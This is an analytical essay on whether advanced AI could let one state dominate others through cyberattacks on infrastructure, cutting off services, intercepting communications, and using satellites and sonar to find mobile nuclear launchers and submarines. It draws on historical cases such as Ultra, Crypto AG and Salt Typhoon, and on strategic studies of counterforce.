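Many operators are slow to do so. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, blames years of neglect and missing basic protections. In the NCSC's figures, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as a deceptive email or a misused account. Old industrial equipment is even harder to protect, because it may be difficult to update or unable to run modern protections.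 If a waterworks relies on such equipment, AI that is better at finding flaws mostly helps its attackers.

In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged that a divide would almost certainly open between systems that keep pace with AI threats and a large proportion that do not. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC now thinks attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure by 2028. Haigh advises dealing with flaws within hours and taking offline any old system that its owner cannot scan, update or monitor. AGI could do a lot of this work, including rewriting old software, but someone would still have to shut down the plant and replace the controller.

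If a leading state uses AI to infiltrate a thousand networks, the AI will probably use similar methods in each, so a defender who catches it in one can tell the others what to look for. Defenders can also use AI in the search. AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of their own research platform, according to a July 2026 post listed by AISI. The leading state might therefore lose much of its access within a week of first using any of it. This favours one large attack over a series of small ones, but a state that uses all its access in one attack can no longer coerce rivals by threatening to use it.

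Ukraine recovered quickly in 2015 because engineers could still work the switches by hand. Isolated and manual systems like these would survive an attack by any AI because it would have no connection to them. But they cost money and need trained staff, and a country that automates its grid may give up both the systems and the staff. Haigh recommends, among other things, tested backups and the ability to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running.

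Whether coercion works probably depends most on how long the damage lasts. A government can endure six hours without power much more easily than six months. An attack can cause lasting damage if it breaks equipment. Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed around a thousand Iranian centrifuges in about 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. Large electrical transformers would be harder to replace, since a new one can take years to arrive.

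Repeated attacks could also make temporary damage last. If AI found new ways in faster than the operator could close the old ones, the power would go out again each time engineers restored it. This is the strongest argument that abundant AI labour would change what intrusion can achieve. None of the 2026 tests measures this, because in each of them the network stays unchanged while the model works on it. A real operator would repair the network, disconnect parts of it and use its own AI.

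### Who gains from repairing first

If every country's infrastructure is vulnerable, a leading state has good reason not to strike first, because its rivals could retaliate and it probably depends on networks more than they do. Repairing its own systems would make an attack more attractive, since the state could then threaten rivals with less to fear from their hackers.

The leading state would find it hard to repair only its own side's systems, because rivals use a lot of the same software. When Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, its customers in Beijing and Moscow can install the repair too. To keep the flaw usable, the leading state would have to leave its own companies exposed to it, or secretly repair their copies and hope that nobody compared them with other copies. Repairing first gives a clearer advantage where a rival runs its own software. Russia and China have both promoted domestic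 software to reduce their reliance on American suppliers, so they could end up with more systems that only they will repair.

Some early evidence comes from Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Mythos Preview to 13 large American companies while barring Chinese ones. A paper described in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* compared the 13 with 267 Chinese technology companies. The American companies disclosed about 120 percent more flaws, roughly 36 extra per company each month. Against 26 large companies from outside China, the gain was only about 40 percent. Early access seems to help, though Anthropic chose the companies, which may have been unusual in other ways, and disclosing a flaw does not mean that customers have installed the repair. Some of the benefit also went to Chinese users, since the 13 include Apple, Microsoft and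 Google.

The head start may be short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In a later test by the evaluation company Vals, also reported in Mediafax's article, a restricted OpenAI model completed about 81 percent of its objectives on simulated networks and a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent. The gap was wider in the more difficult scenario, where OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's reached 21.

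A leading state could repair its main software in a few months, but probably not its waterworks and substations, which take years to replace. By the time it finished, rivals might well have the attack tools it started with. Repairing first would give it a lasting advantage only if AGI also sped up the physical work, or if the state kept a much longer lead than today's AI companies have.

### Dependence and the power to withdraw

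The companies that Anthropic left out went without a service but suffered no intrusion. Withholding a service as leverage has a longer record of results than sabotage.

Ukraine's reliance on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is the clearest wartime case. Terminals began arriving days after the attack on Viasat, and the Ukrainian army came to rely on tens of thousands of them for communications and drones. According to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk refused in September 2022 to extend coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off while pressing it for a minerals deal, but Musk denied this. Ukraine signed a revised deal that April, but it needed American help in so many other ways that nobody can say what part Starlink played.

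Nobody had to break into anything to gain this leverage, and it lasted after Ukraine noticed it. But Ukraine was a partner fighting for survival, with no good substitute. For a long time, one businessman also held more of this leverage than the US government did, so a state that wants to use such a company as a weapon first has to be able to command it.

Cloud computing creates a similar dependence in peacetime. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 percent of the European market, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cloud services across much of Asia and the Middle East. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the service within days. A state with legal power over the provider could make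 such a cutoff last. It could also use the provider to see or alter the customer's stored data without having to break in.

The best example of successful coercion is the US ban on supplying chips and other parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The United States imposed the ban in April 2018 because ZTE had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. It got its supplies back in July after agreeing to a billion-dollar fine and replacing its board. The ban worked because ZTE had no other source for essential parts and could end the harm by complying.

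The United States later cut off Huawei, with different results. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, but in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. Withdrawing a product gives the customer, and everyone watching, a reason to build a replacement, so this kind of leverage is strongest the first time a state uses it.

AGI could create a deeper dependence than any of these. A country that let foreign AI run its ports, write its software and maintain its grid would lose much of its workforce if the owner withdrew it, and might have no one left who knew how to do the work. An owner that kept its AGI on its own computers could cut off any customer at any time.

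It could not do so with a model that customers had already downloaded because, as AISI points out, the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it after release. The open models were also cheaper in AISI's tests, where a full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with one Chinese model and $1.19 with the other. A country running such a model on its own chips has little to fear from a foreign owner, although it may still need that owner's government to let it buy more chips. Closed AGI would therefore give its owner much leverage only if its lead over downloadable models were longer than the few months that separated closed and open models on cyber tasks in 2026.

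The states that a leading state would most want to dominate tend to depend on it least. China has its own clouds, telecoms networks and AI models, but advanced chips are its main weakness. Russia lost Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Ericsson as regular suppliers after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It filled gaps with smuggled goods, pirated software and Chinese equipment, and continued the war.

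## Intercepting communications

Hackers who break into a rival's telephone network can leave it running and listen to calls. Listening does no damage by itself, so the leading state gains from it only if it can act on what it hears. Six stages lie between the signal and the action, and AGI would speed up some of them far more than others.

### From signal to decision

| Stage | What it involves | Main limit so far | What AGI would add |
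|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Copying signals from cables, radio, phone companies or devices | Access and storage | Help with breaking in |
| Decryption | Making encrypted messages readable | Mathematics, unless the target makes mistakes | Little against a sound cipher, a lot against mistakes |
| Selection | Picking out the few messages worth reading | Labour | A great deal |
| Translation | Transcribing speech and translating it, slang included | Labour | A great deal, though ordinary AI does much of it already |
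| Analysis | Working out what the messages mean together, and whether to believe them | Labour and judgement | Probably a lot |
| Use | Getting a leader to act without exposing the source | Leaders' attention and their power to act | Little |

Documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked in 2013 show that intelligence agencies collected far more communications than they examined. Britain's PRESTON programme intercepted the calls, texts and internet data of people and organisations whom a minister had approved as targets. In one six-month period it collected more than 5 million communications, and nobody viewed 97 percent of them, according to a secret 2009 study that The Intercept (2016) published. If reviewing each communication took two minutes (an invented figure), the unviewed ones would have kept about 160 people busy full time over those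 six months. British officials warned in 2010 that MI5, the domestic security service, might miss life-saving intelligence in data it already had.

The NSA had the same problem on a larger scale. In 2011 one of its managers expected a terabyte of new data every second by the end of the year, according to The Intercept (2015). A slideshow from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, gave the example that an analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up, but three hundred leads with ten interesting ones are probably not much use.

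Ordinary AI is already easing this shortage of labour. NSA software identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, according to The Cipher Brief, so analysts can concentrate on a small fraction of millions of intercepts. David Imbordino, the agency's cybersecurity chief, said in September 2026 that it was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more" (Defense One, 2026). Smaller states are doing this too. Israel's Unit 8200 has trained a language model on millions of intercepted Palestinian conversations, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. A rival without AGI can therefore get much of the same benefit.

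AGI would let a state read everything it collects, but this would produce many false alarms. Suppose a state collects a billion messages a day, a hundred of them matter, and its AI wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand. The state would get about a million false leads a day along with the hundred real ones. AGI could do better than a filter because it could check each lead against everything else the state knows. But it could not learn from the messages what a rival's president will do in a crisis if she hasn't decided yet.

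More labour does little for the last stage, in which leaders read intelligence and act on it. Stalin received repeated warnings of the German invasion in 1941 and dismissed them. Leaders have only a few hours a day for reading, and acting on an intercept may alert the target. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated intelligence already reaches senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. This saves time, but Just Security argues that language models undermine the standards meant to make intelligence reliable, so leaders might act faster on worse information.

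### What a sound cipher protects

AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, has at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). A billion computers that each tried a trillion keys a second would need nearly 11 billion years to try them all. AGI could not guess the key any faster, because the key is a random number that reasoning cannot predict.

An AGI might find a mathematical shortcut for breaking widely used encryption, since nobody has proved that none exists. SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, was a candidate to become an American standard, and researchers had studied the idea behind it for about ten years. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two mathematicians in Belgium, found an attack that broke it in about an hour on an ordinary processor. An AGI that was better at mathematics than any human might find more such attacks, and the state that owned it would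 have strong reason to keep them secret.

Even an AGI could not read a message encrypted with a correctly used one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length, unless it had the key. The sender must use each key only once and deliver it securely beforehand, which makes the method impractical for a whole government but practical for a few important embassies. Soviet officials reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which allowed American codebreakers to read parts of about 3,000 messages.

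Mistakes also made possible much of Ultra, the British name for intelligence from deciphered German messages in the Second World War. The Enigma machine had about 159 quintillion settings, far too many to try by hand. But it never turned a letter into itself, and its operators often sent predictable phrases, such as the headings of weather reports. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park built on earlier Polish work and used these weaknesses to rule out most settings by machine.

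The Allies used Ultra to locate German submarines and steer convoys around them. Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British intelligence, thought it had shortened the war by at least two years, though nobody can test that. Ultra also had serious failures. In February 1942 the submarines began using an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could read hardly any of their traffic for ten months. The British commander on Crete had detailed warning of the German airborne attack in May 1941 and still lost the island. Germany kept its orders for the Ardennes offensive of December 1944 off the radio and surprised the Allies.

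A secure internet connection usually begins with a public-key method, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if they have never communicated before. A large enough quantum computer could break the older public-key methods. Nobody is known to have built one that large, but a state can record a rival's traffic now and keep it until somebody does.

In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published three standards to replace the vulnerable methods. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. All three rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, even with a quantum computer. AES needs less change, because the best known quantum attack reduces a 256-bit key to roughly the strength of a 128-bit one, which is still infeasible to break.

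If AGI helped the leading state build a quantum computer early, that state could read what a rival had sent with older encryption, including years of recorded messages, but not what the rival sent with post-quantum encryption. The post-quantum standards are public, so a rival can adopt them without AGI. Replacing old equipment takes time, however, and in October 2026 the NSA (2026) was still announcing measures to help move American national security systems to the new standards.

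### Ways around the cipher

An intelligence agency can sell its target a weak cipher instead of having to break a sound one. The Swiss company Crypto AG supplied encryption machines to about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to Daily Sabah (2020). The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service each secretly owned half of the company from June 1970, and the CIA became the sole owner in 1994, according to the Crypto Museum. The two agencies rigged the machines so they could easily read customers' messages. An internal CIA history quoted in the Daily Herald calls the operation "the intelligence coup of the century".

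The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so the operation exposed some of their friends' traffic but not their own. It also depended on no one fixing the machines. In 1977 the NSA complained that Syrian diplomatic traffic had suddenly become unreadable. Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto AG, had apparently fixed the machines in Damascus without permission, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, and the chief executive fired him.

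A state that supplied AGI could plant weaknesses in the software its AI wrote for foreign ministries, then use them to intercept messages. Its main rivals would expect this. In 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had planted a weakness in an American standard for generating random numbers, and NIST withdrew the standard the next year. China has since started looking for post-quantum algorithms of its own.

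Breaking into a phone or laptop also gets around a secure cipher, because the device has to show its owner the readable message. An intruder on a minister's phone can read messages before the phone encrypts them, even if it uses the new standards. The hacking skills that AISI measured in 2026 therefore matter more here than mathematical talent.

Encryption usually leaves the record of who contacted whom in the open as well, since the network needs to know where to deliver a call. These records include the numbers, the time and length of each call and where the caller was. Even without the conversation, they can reveal a great deal about someone's work and intimate relationships, as TRT World explains in *US accuses China group of stealing Americans' metadata in hacking campaign*. A burst of calls between a defence ministry and its fuel depots might give away preparations for war. (Payment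 records and location data can add to the picture.)

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state-backed group, stole such records in bulk. It broke into at least nine American telecoms and broadband companies, including Verizon and AT&T (Gallagher, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, 2026). According to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025), the intrusions go back to at least 2019, and the hackers reached the systems that several companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. China denies responsibility.

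The Salt Typhoon hackers took records from huge numbers of people but listened to only a few. They first identified the phones' owners and then spied on those who were "government targets of interest", according to Fortune (2024). CyberScoop's *Salt Typhoon telecom breach remarkable for its ‘indiscriminate’ targeting, FBI official says* (2025) quotes an FBI official who described the collection of call records as gigantic. The hackers stole information from well over a million Americans, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026), but the FBI (2025) says they took only a "limited number" of private communications. AGI could examine all of these people as closely as Salt Typhoon examined its few chosen targets, and might find useful people among the targets' friends and assistants.

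Fortune (2024) reported that, as of December 2024, the White House did not believe the hackers had compromised any classified communications. The theft is not known to have led to any concession by the United States. The FBI says it does not know exactly what China plans to do with the data.

Defending the networks would not have required exceptional skill. Some of the flaws the hackers used dated from 2018, and companies had not installed the patches. In June 2022, a report for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found major structural weaknesses in the networks, but CISA withheld it from the public for four years. In February 2026, officials still had not confirmed that the hackers were gone. A rival's communications may therefore remain easy to intercept for years after the rival learns of the problem.

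### What reading is worth in a negotiation

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 is an unusually clear case of codebreaking changing the result of a negotiation. The main naval powers met to limit their battleships, and Japan wanted seven tons for every ten the United States had. Shortly before the conference, an American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley broke Japan's diplomatic code, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*. The American negotiators learned that Japan would settle for less, and they held out until it accepted six tons for every ten.

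The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000. At the ten-to-seven ratio Japan wanted, it would have had 367,500, so the dispute was over 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Some of the decrypted Japanese messages arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed, according to NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021), though others helped the Americans hold Japan to the lowest ratio it would accept. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. Japan backed out of the naval treaties in 1936. By then it knew about the codebreaking, because Herbert Yardley, who had led it, had lost his job and written a best-selling book about it.

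Intercepting a rival's communications can get a state a better deal in negotiations. Suppose the leading state and a rival are dividing a gain of 100, and the rival would accept 30 rather than have no deal. If the leading state doesn't know this, it offers 50 and keeps 50. If it has read the rival's instructions to its negotiators, it offers 31 and keeps 69, which is 19 more.

The rival can reduce this loss in at least three ways.

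The rival state can bind its negotiators. If its parliament passes a law against accepting less than 45, and the government cannot get around it, the leading state has to offer about 46 and gains only 4 from reading the instructions, instead of 19. A bluff would not work, because the leading state would also read the private message in which the government admitted that it would settle for 30. Binding is risky, though, because there will be no deal if the leading state has bound itself to offer less than 45.

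A rival whose messages are being intercepted can plant false ones. Suppose the two states are dividing 100 points, and the leading state reads an instruction to the rival's negotiators to accept nothing below 45. It suspects that the message is fake and that the true minimum is still 30. Offering 46 is safe and leaves the leading state with 54. Offering 31 leaves it with 69 if the message is fake, but with nothing if the message is real and the refusal ends the talks. The lower offer is better on average only if the chance of a fake is above 54/69, or about 78 percent. A false message can therefore work even on a reader who thinks it is probably false. AGI would make such tricks harder, because it could compare the message with thousands of others, and the rival would have to deceive many of its own officials to keep all the messages consistent.

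The rival state can also use couriers. If the instructions travel on paper, the leading state has to guess again and offers 50. Japan could hardly have done this in 1921, when its delegates were weeks from Tokyo by ship, but a courier can now fly almost anywhere in a day or two. Couriers are fast enough to deliver a negotiating position but too slow for running an air defence network or a central bank. A spy agency can also follow them, as the CIA did to find Osama bin Laden.

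### Better terms or control

Reading a rival's communications gets the leading state better terms, but not control over the rival. In the example, the rival would have refused 29 however many of its messages the leading state read, because it would have been better off with no deal. To get the rival to accept less, the leading state has to make refusal more painful, perhaps by threatening the rival's power grid. If that threat cut the rival's minimum to 10, the leading state could offer 11 and keep 89. It would learn from the intercepted messages how low it could go, but the rival would accept because of the threat.

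The United States had very good access to Iran's messages during the hostage crisis of 1979–81 because Iran used Crypto AG machines. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA at the time, later told *The Washington Post* that he could answer President Carter's questions about Iran's reactions roughly 85 percent of the time. Iran still held the hostages for 444 days, and the United States released frozen Iranian assets as part of the deal that freed them.

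Of the digital means of domination, interception comes closest to giving a state control over individuals. A state that finds evidence of bribery in a minister's messages can threaten to publish it. Such blackmail is part of the reason to worry about what Harari calls data colonialism, in which one country controls another through its data. AGI could search the messages of every official in a country for such secrets. But a blackmailed minister can confess or resign, and a government that discovered several cases would start to suspect its other officials.

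Access to nearly everything a rival's government wrote would be worth more to the leading state than a series of good bargains. The leading state could learn of a secret AGI project early enough to sabotage it, or of an alliance before its members had agreed on terms, though it would need other means to stop either. It might also learn that the rival's leaders really would use nuclear weapons rather than give in, and have to forgo a demand it might otherwise have made.

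## Sensing from space and from digital traces

A nuclear-armed rival can refuse the leading state's largest demands as long as enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Missile silos are fixed and satellites can photograph them, so survival depends mostly on weapons that move and hide, which are carried by submarines and missile-launching trucks. The boldest claim about AGI and sensing is that a state could use AGI to find all of these submarines and trucks.

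Sensing has more ordinary uses too, such as following army convoys, sanctioned oil tankers or a minister's car. As with intercepted messages, the state still has to be able to act on what it learns. In the winter of 2021–22, commercial satellites photographed Russian forces gathering around Ukraine and the US government publicly warned of an invasion, but Russia still invaded.

### What satellites see and how often they look

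Optical satellites take photographs, and the best commercial ones show objects about 30 centimetres across, but they need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out microwaves and build a picture from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Radio-detecting satellites pick up transmissions from ships, radars and radios. They often fly in small groups and locate a transmitter by comparing the signals they receive, but they cannot detect a target that is not transmitting.

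A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and has any one place in view for about ten minutes, so frequent coverage takes many satellites. The table gives rough figures for the end of 2025, and the revisit rates are mostly the operators' own claims.

| Constellation | Type | Satellites | How often it can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet (US) | Optical, about 3 m detail | About 200 | Most land once a day |
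| WorldView Legion (US) | Optical, about 30 cm detail | 6, plus older craft | Up to 15 times a day in some places |
| Jilin-1 (China) | Mainly optical | Over 100 | 35 to 40 times a day |
| ICEYE (Finland) | Radar | About 60 launched | Several times a day |
| HawkEye 360 (US) | Radio-detecting | About 30 | Several times a day |

Governments have more. The American spy-satellite agency launched over 200 satellites in about two years, and keeps their abilities secret.

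AI helps with detection, because satellites already collect more than analysts can look at. China parades its missile launchers through Beijing, so anyone can collect pictures of them and train a model to search for the same shapes. AI can also help with tracking, by judging whether a truck in one image is the same truck seen forty minutes earlier. And it can help combine sources, for instance by pointing a radar satellite at the place where a radio has just transmitted. AGI would presumably do all this better and decide where to look next, but it could not make a satellite arrive sooner or recover something that no sensor recorded.

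### Phones, cameras and data for sale

Data from phones and cameras on the ground can fill some of the gaps between satellite passes. On New Year's Day 2023 a Ukrainian strike killed at least 89 Russian soldiers in Makiivka, by Russia's count, and the Russian defence ministry said their phones had revealed their location. In 2025 Western agencies reported that Russian military intelligence had targeted about 10,000 internet-connected cameras, most of them in Ukraine, to track aid shipments.

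Other traces are for sale. In 2024 a data broker gave German and American journalists 3.6 billion phone locations in Germany as a free sample. Some came from Büchel, an air base that reportedly holds American nuclear bombs. In January 2025 *Le Monde* reported that crew members of France's missile submarines had logged runs at their base on the fitness app Strava, and that gaps in the logs showed when they were on patrol.

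An analyst might need weeks to trace one crew this way, whereas AGI could follow every crew at once. It might notice that forty phones in a garrison town had gone silent on the same night, which could mean that a missile unit had left. That would be a useful warning, though it would not show where the unit had gone. A rival can keep phones away from its nuclear forces, but would find it harder to keep them away from the troops' families, their suppliers and every driver who passes them on the road.

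### The case that hiding is getting harder

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017), written before the current worry about AGI, is the best-known argument that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear arsenals. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. States have protected their weapons by putting missiles in reinforced silos (hardening), by concealing them, and by having many weapons of different kinds. Arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War, which weakens the last of these protections.

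Hardening has lost the most effectiveness. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's Belfer Center brief about their article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 odds, compared with about two at today's.

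Concealment remains more effective. Lieber and Press note that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. They argue that better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing have made finding such missiles easier, though still a major challenge. They expect the strongest countries to keep their forces safe while weaker ones struggle, so a leading state might disarm a small nuclear power long before it could disarm a large one.

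North Korea is the obvious test case. According to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026), the country's truck-mounted missiles are highly survivable once they disperse to the field. That leaves open how many would survive a surprise attack in their garrisons. Lieber himself told Inside Science that the North Koreans would have countermeasures to whatever the United States developed.

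In a 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society, critics objected that Lieber and Press had offered no comparative analysis of hiders and seekers. The sensors might become more vulnerable to jamming and anti-satellite weapons.

### How far a launcher can drive

A launcher that travels at 40 km/h and goes unseen for an hour could be anywhere within 40 km of its last known position. The area of that circle is π × 40², or about 5,000 square kilometres. If it goes unseen for only five minutes, it can travel 3.3 km, and the area is about 35 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the gap, so a gap twelve times as long gives a search area 144 times as large. Jilin-1's claimed rate works out at a pass roughly every 40 minutes, which leaves about 2,200 square kilometres, and about half of those passes come at night, when ordinary cameras see little. (Real search areas are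 smaller, since a heavy truck mostly has to stay on roads.)

The size of the area determines how many weapons an attack would need. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that in most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. Suppose each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km (an invented figure). Destroying one launcher that has gone unseen for an hour would then take almost 180 warheads. The United States deploys roughly 1,700 warheads on its long-range forces, enough to destroy about nine such launchers. If each launcher had gone unseen for only five minutes, one or two warheads per launcher might be enough.

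So persistent tracking would matter a great deal if a state could achieve it. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a radar system the United States was then planning could continuously track China's DF-31 launchers, although he did not think the launchers were certain to survive, given the size of the American arsenal. MacDonald (2021), in *Hide and Seek*, simulated radar constellations designed for the task and found that a state would need 50 or more satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. ICEYE has launched more than 50 satellites, but each of MacDonald's would cost billions of dollars, so he clearly has much more capable ones in mind.

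He also found that cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat the system. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that other studies underestimate how well launchers can hide because they implicitly assume that crews operate the launchers badly. A well-run force can choose when to move and stop under cover. It can also drive faster, and doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the search area.

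The strongest reply is that AI could make near-total surveillance affordable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that such surveillance has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with a large AI lead could then build radar constellations, undersea drones and interceptors faster than its rival could afford to counter them.

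His own figures support a smaller saving. At the two American rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, a twofold to threefold saving. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, including materials, components and technicians' wages, by 68 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that components would get much cheaper, since a satellite part that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Even with a threefold saving, a $300 billion constellation would cost $100 billion, which a great power could pay if it thought the system would work.

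### Why 95 percent is not enough

Suppose the leading state can find each of a rival's 100 launchers with 95 percent probability. On average it will miss five. If the detections are independent, the probability that it finds all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. To have a 50 percent chance of finding them all, it would need to find each launcher with 99.3 percent probability. For a 90 percent chance, it would need 99.9 percent per launcher.

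The sensors' misses may not be independent. If the sensors fail for a shared reason, such as a new kind of camouflage netting, they will miss many launchers at once. In the extreme case, the state would have a 95 percent chance of finding all 100 launchers and a 5 percent chance of finding none. Complete success would be much more likely than if the misses were independent, but failure would be catastrophic, and the state might not know beforehand whether its sensors would work.

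Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, build their case on this need for completeness in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay on whether AI will let a state escape retaliation. They accept that AI could shrink the search area for mobile launchers by orders of magnitude. But an attacker would have to find every launcher deep inside enemy territory and destroy them all within minutes or hours, along with the rest of the rival's nuclear forces. Rivals can respond cheaply, by hanging netting over roads or building decoys, or in a crisis by shooting down satellites.

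An attacker also could not rehearse the strike. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave locations for all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Even if the locations were right, the president could check them only by attacking.

Both allow that a very fast jump in AI could change this, because their argument relies on rivals having time to respond. But netting and decoys are quick to put up, and a worried state could do so years before it knew whether it needed them.

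### How AI helps the side that hides

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will not make a disarming strike possible, partly because it is also useful for deception. To find hidden weapons, a state has to merge noisy and contradictory reports from many kinds of sensor. Geist thinks that doing this well enough for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer, and that a defender can make the problem as hard as it likes by adding decoys. The political scientist James Fearon sets out and largely endorses Geist's case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

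Suppose the rival builds 900 decoys to go with its 100 launchers, and the leading state's AI classifies each vehicle correctly 95 percent of the time. The AI would flag 95 real launchers and 45 decoys, and mistake five real launchers for decoys. To be sure of hitting those five, the leading state would have to strike all 1,000 vehicles. If better decoys cut the AI's accuracy to 80 percent, it would miss 20 real launchers.

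The rival's own AI could make the decoys more convincing by choosing their routes, imitating the radio traffic of a real missile unit, and testing the results against the kind of image-recognition software that the other side probably uses. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "fog of war machine", an AI that produces elaborate deceptions, among the weapons that might erode nuclear deterrence. An attacker could use one to disguise its preparations, but it seems at least as useful to a defender who needs only a few missiles to go unnoticed.

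Some ways of hiding don't require AI. Fearon points out that even a superintelligence could not predict a decision someone makes by tossing a coin in private. If a launcher crew chooses each turn by coin toss, its route has no pattern for the AI to learn, though a satellite could still see which way the truck went.

How well this argument holds depends on the gap in ability between the two AIs. Geist's intractability claim is about limits that apply to any computer, but a decoy that fools today's software might not fool AGI that can compare years of images and notice that one truck is never refuelled. The rival would then have to stage refuelling for its decoys, which takes money and labour, so a poor country might give up sooner than a rich one.

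### Submarines

Submarines are much harder to find than trucks. Seawater blocks almost all radar and radio waves, so navies mostly rely on sound. Low-frequency sound travels a long way underwater, but layers of different temperature and saltiness bend it, and noise from waves, animals and a growing number of merchant ships can mask it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide because neither crew has heard the other.

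Better signal-processing software cannot in general make up for quieter submarines and louder seas. Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a sonar system sensitive enough to catch fainter submarines will also raise more false alarms. The distance at which listening devices can detect submarines seems to be shrinking despite improvements in sonar.

A submarine is also hard to find again once contact is lost. After a day undetected, one moving at 9 km/h (a slow patrol speed, chosen for illustration) could be anywhere in an area of about 150,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Greece.

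*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the technologies people most often expect to expose submarines. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, can improve detection, and that the improvement is gradual. He thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Pimpale disagrees. He proposes radar satellites that spot the faint wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites that could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones that would follow whatever the satellites found. Research has shown that radar can pick up wakes under certain conditions, but this falls far short of tracking every submarine in every sea. An article from City St George's, University of London, argues more modestly that each improvement in AI modelling reduces the obstacles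 the ocean presents. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator, warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that new sensors and data analysis might expose both submarines and mobile missiles so well that states could no longer be sure of retaliating. Sanchez's study is the most direct test of her warning about submarines, and its findings count against it.

Submarines have been trackable before, though. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and at times it trailed every one at sea. Soviet boats were noisier then, and many had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. This could happen again if a state with AGI found a new way to track submarines before its rivals understood the danger.

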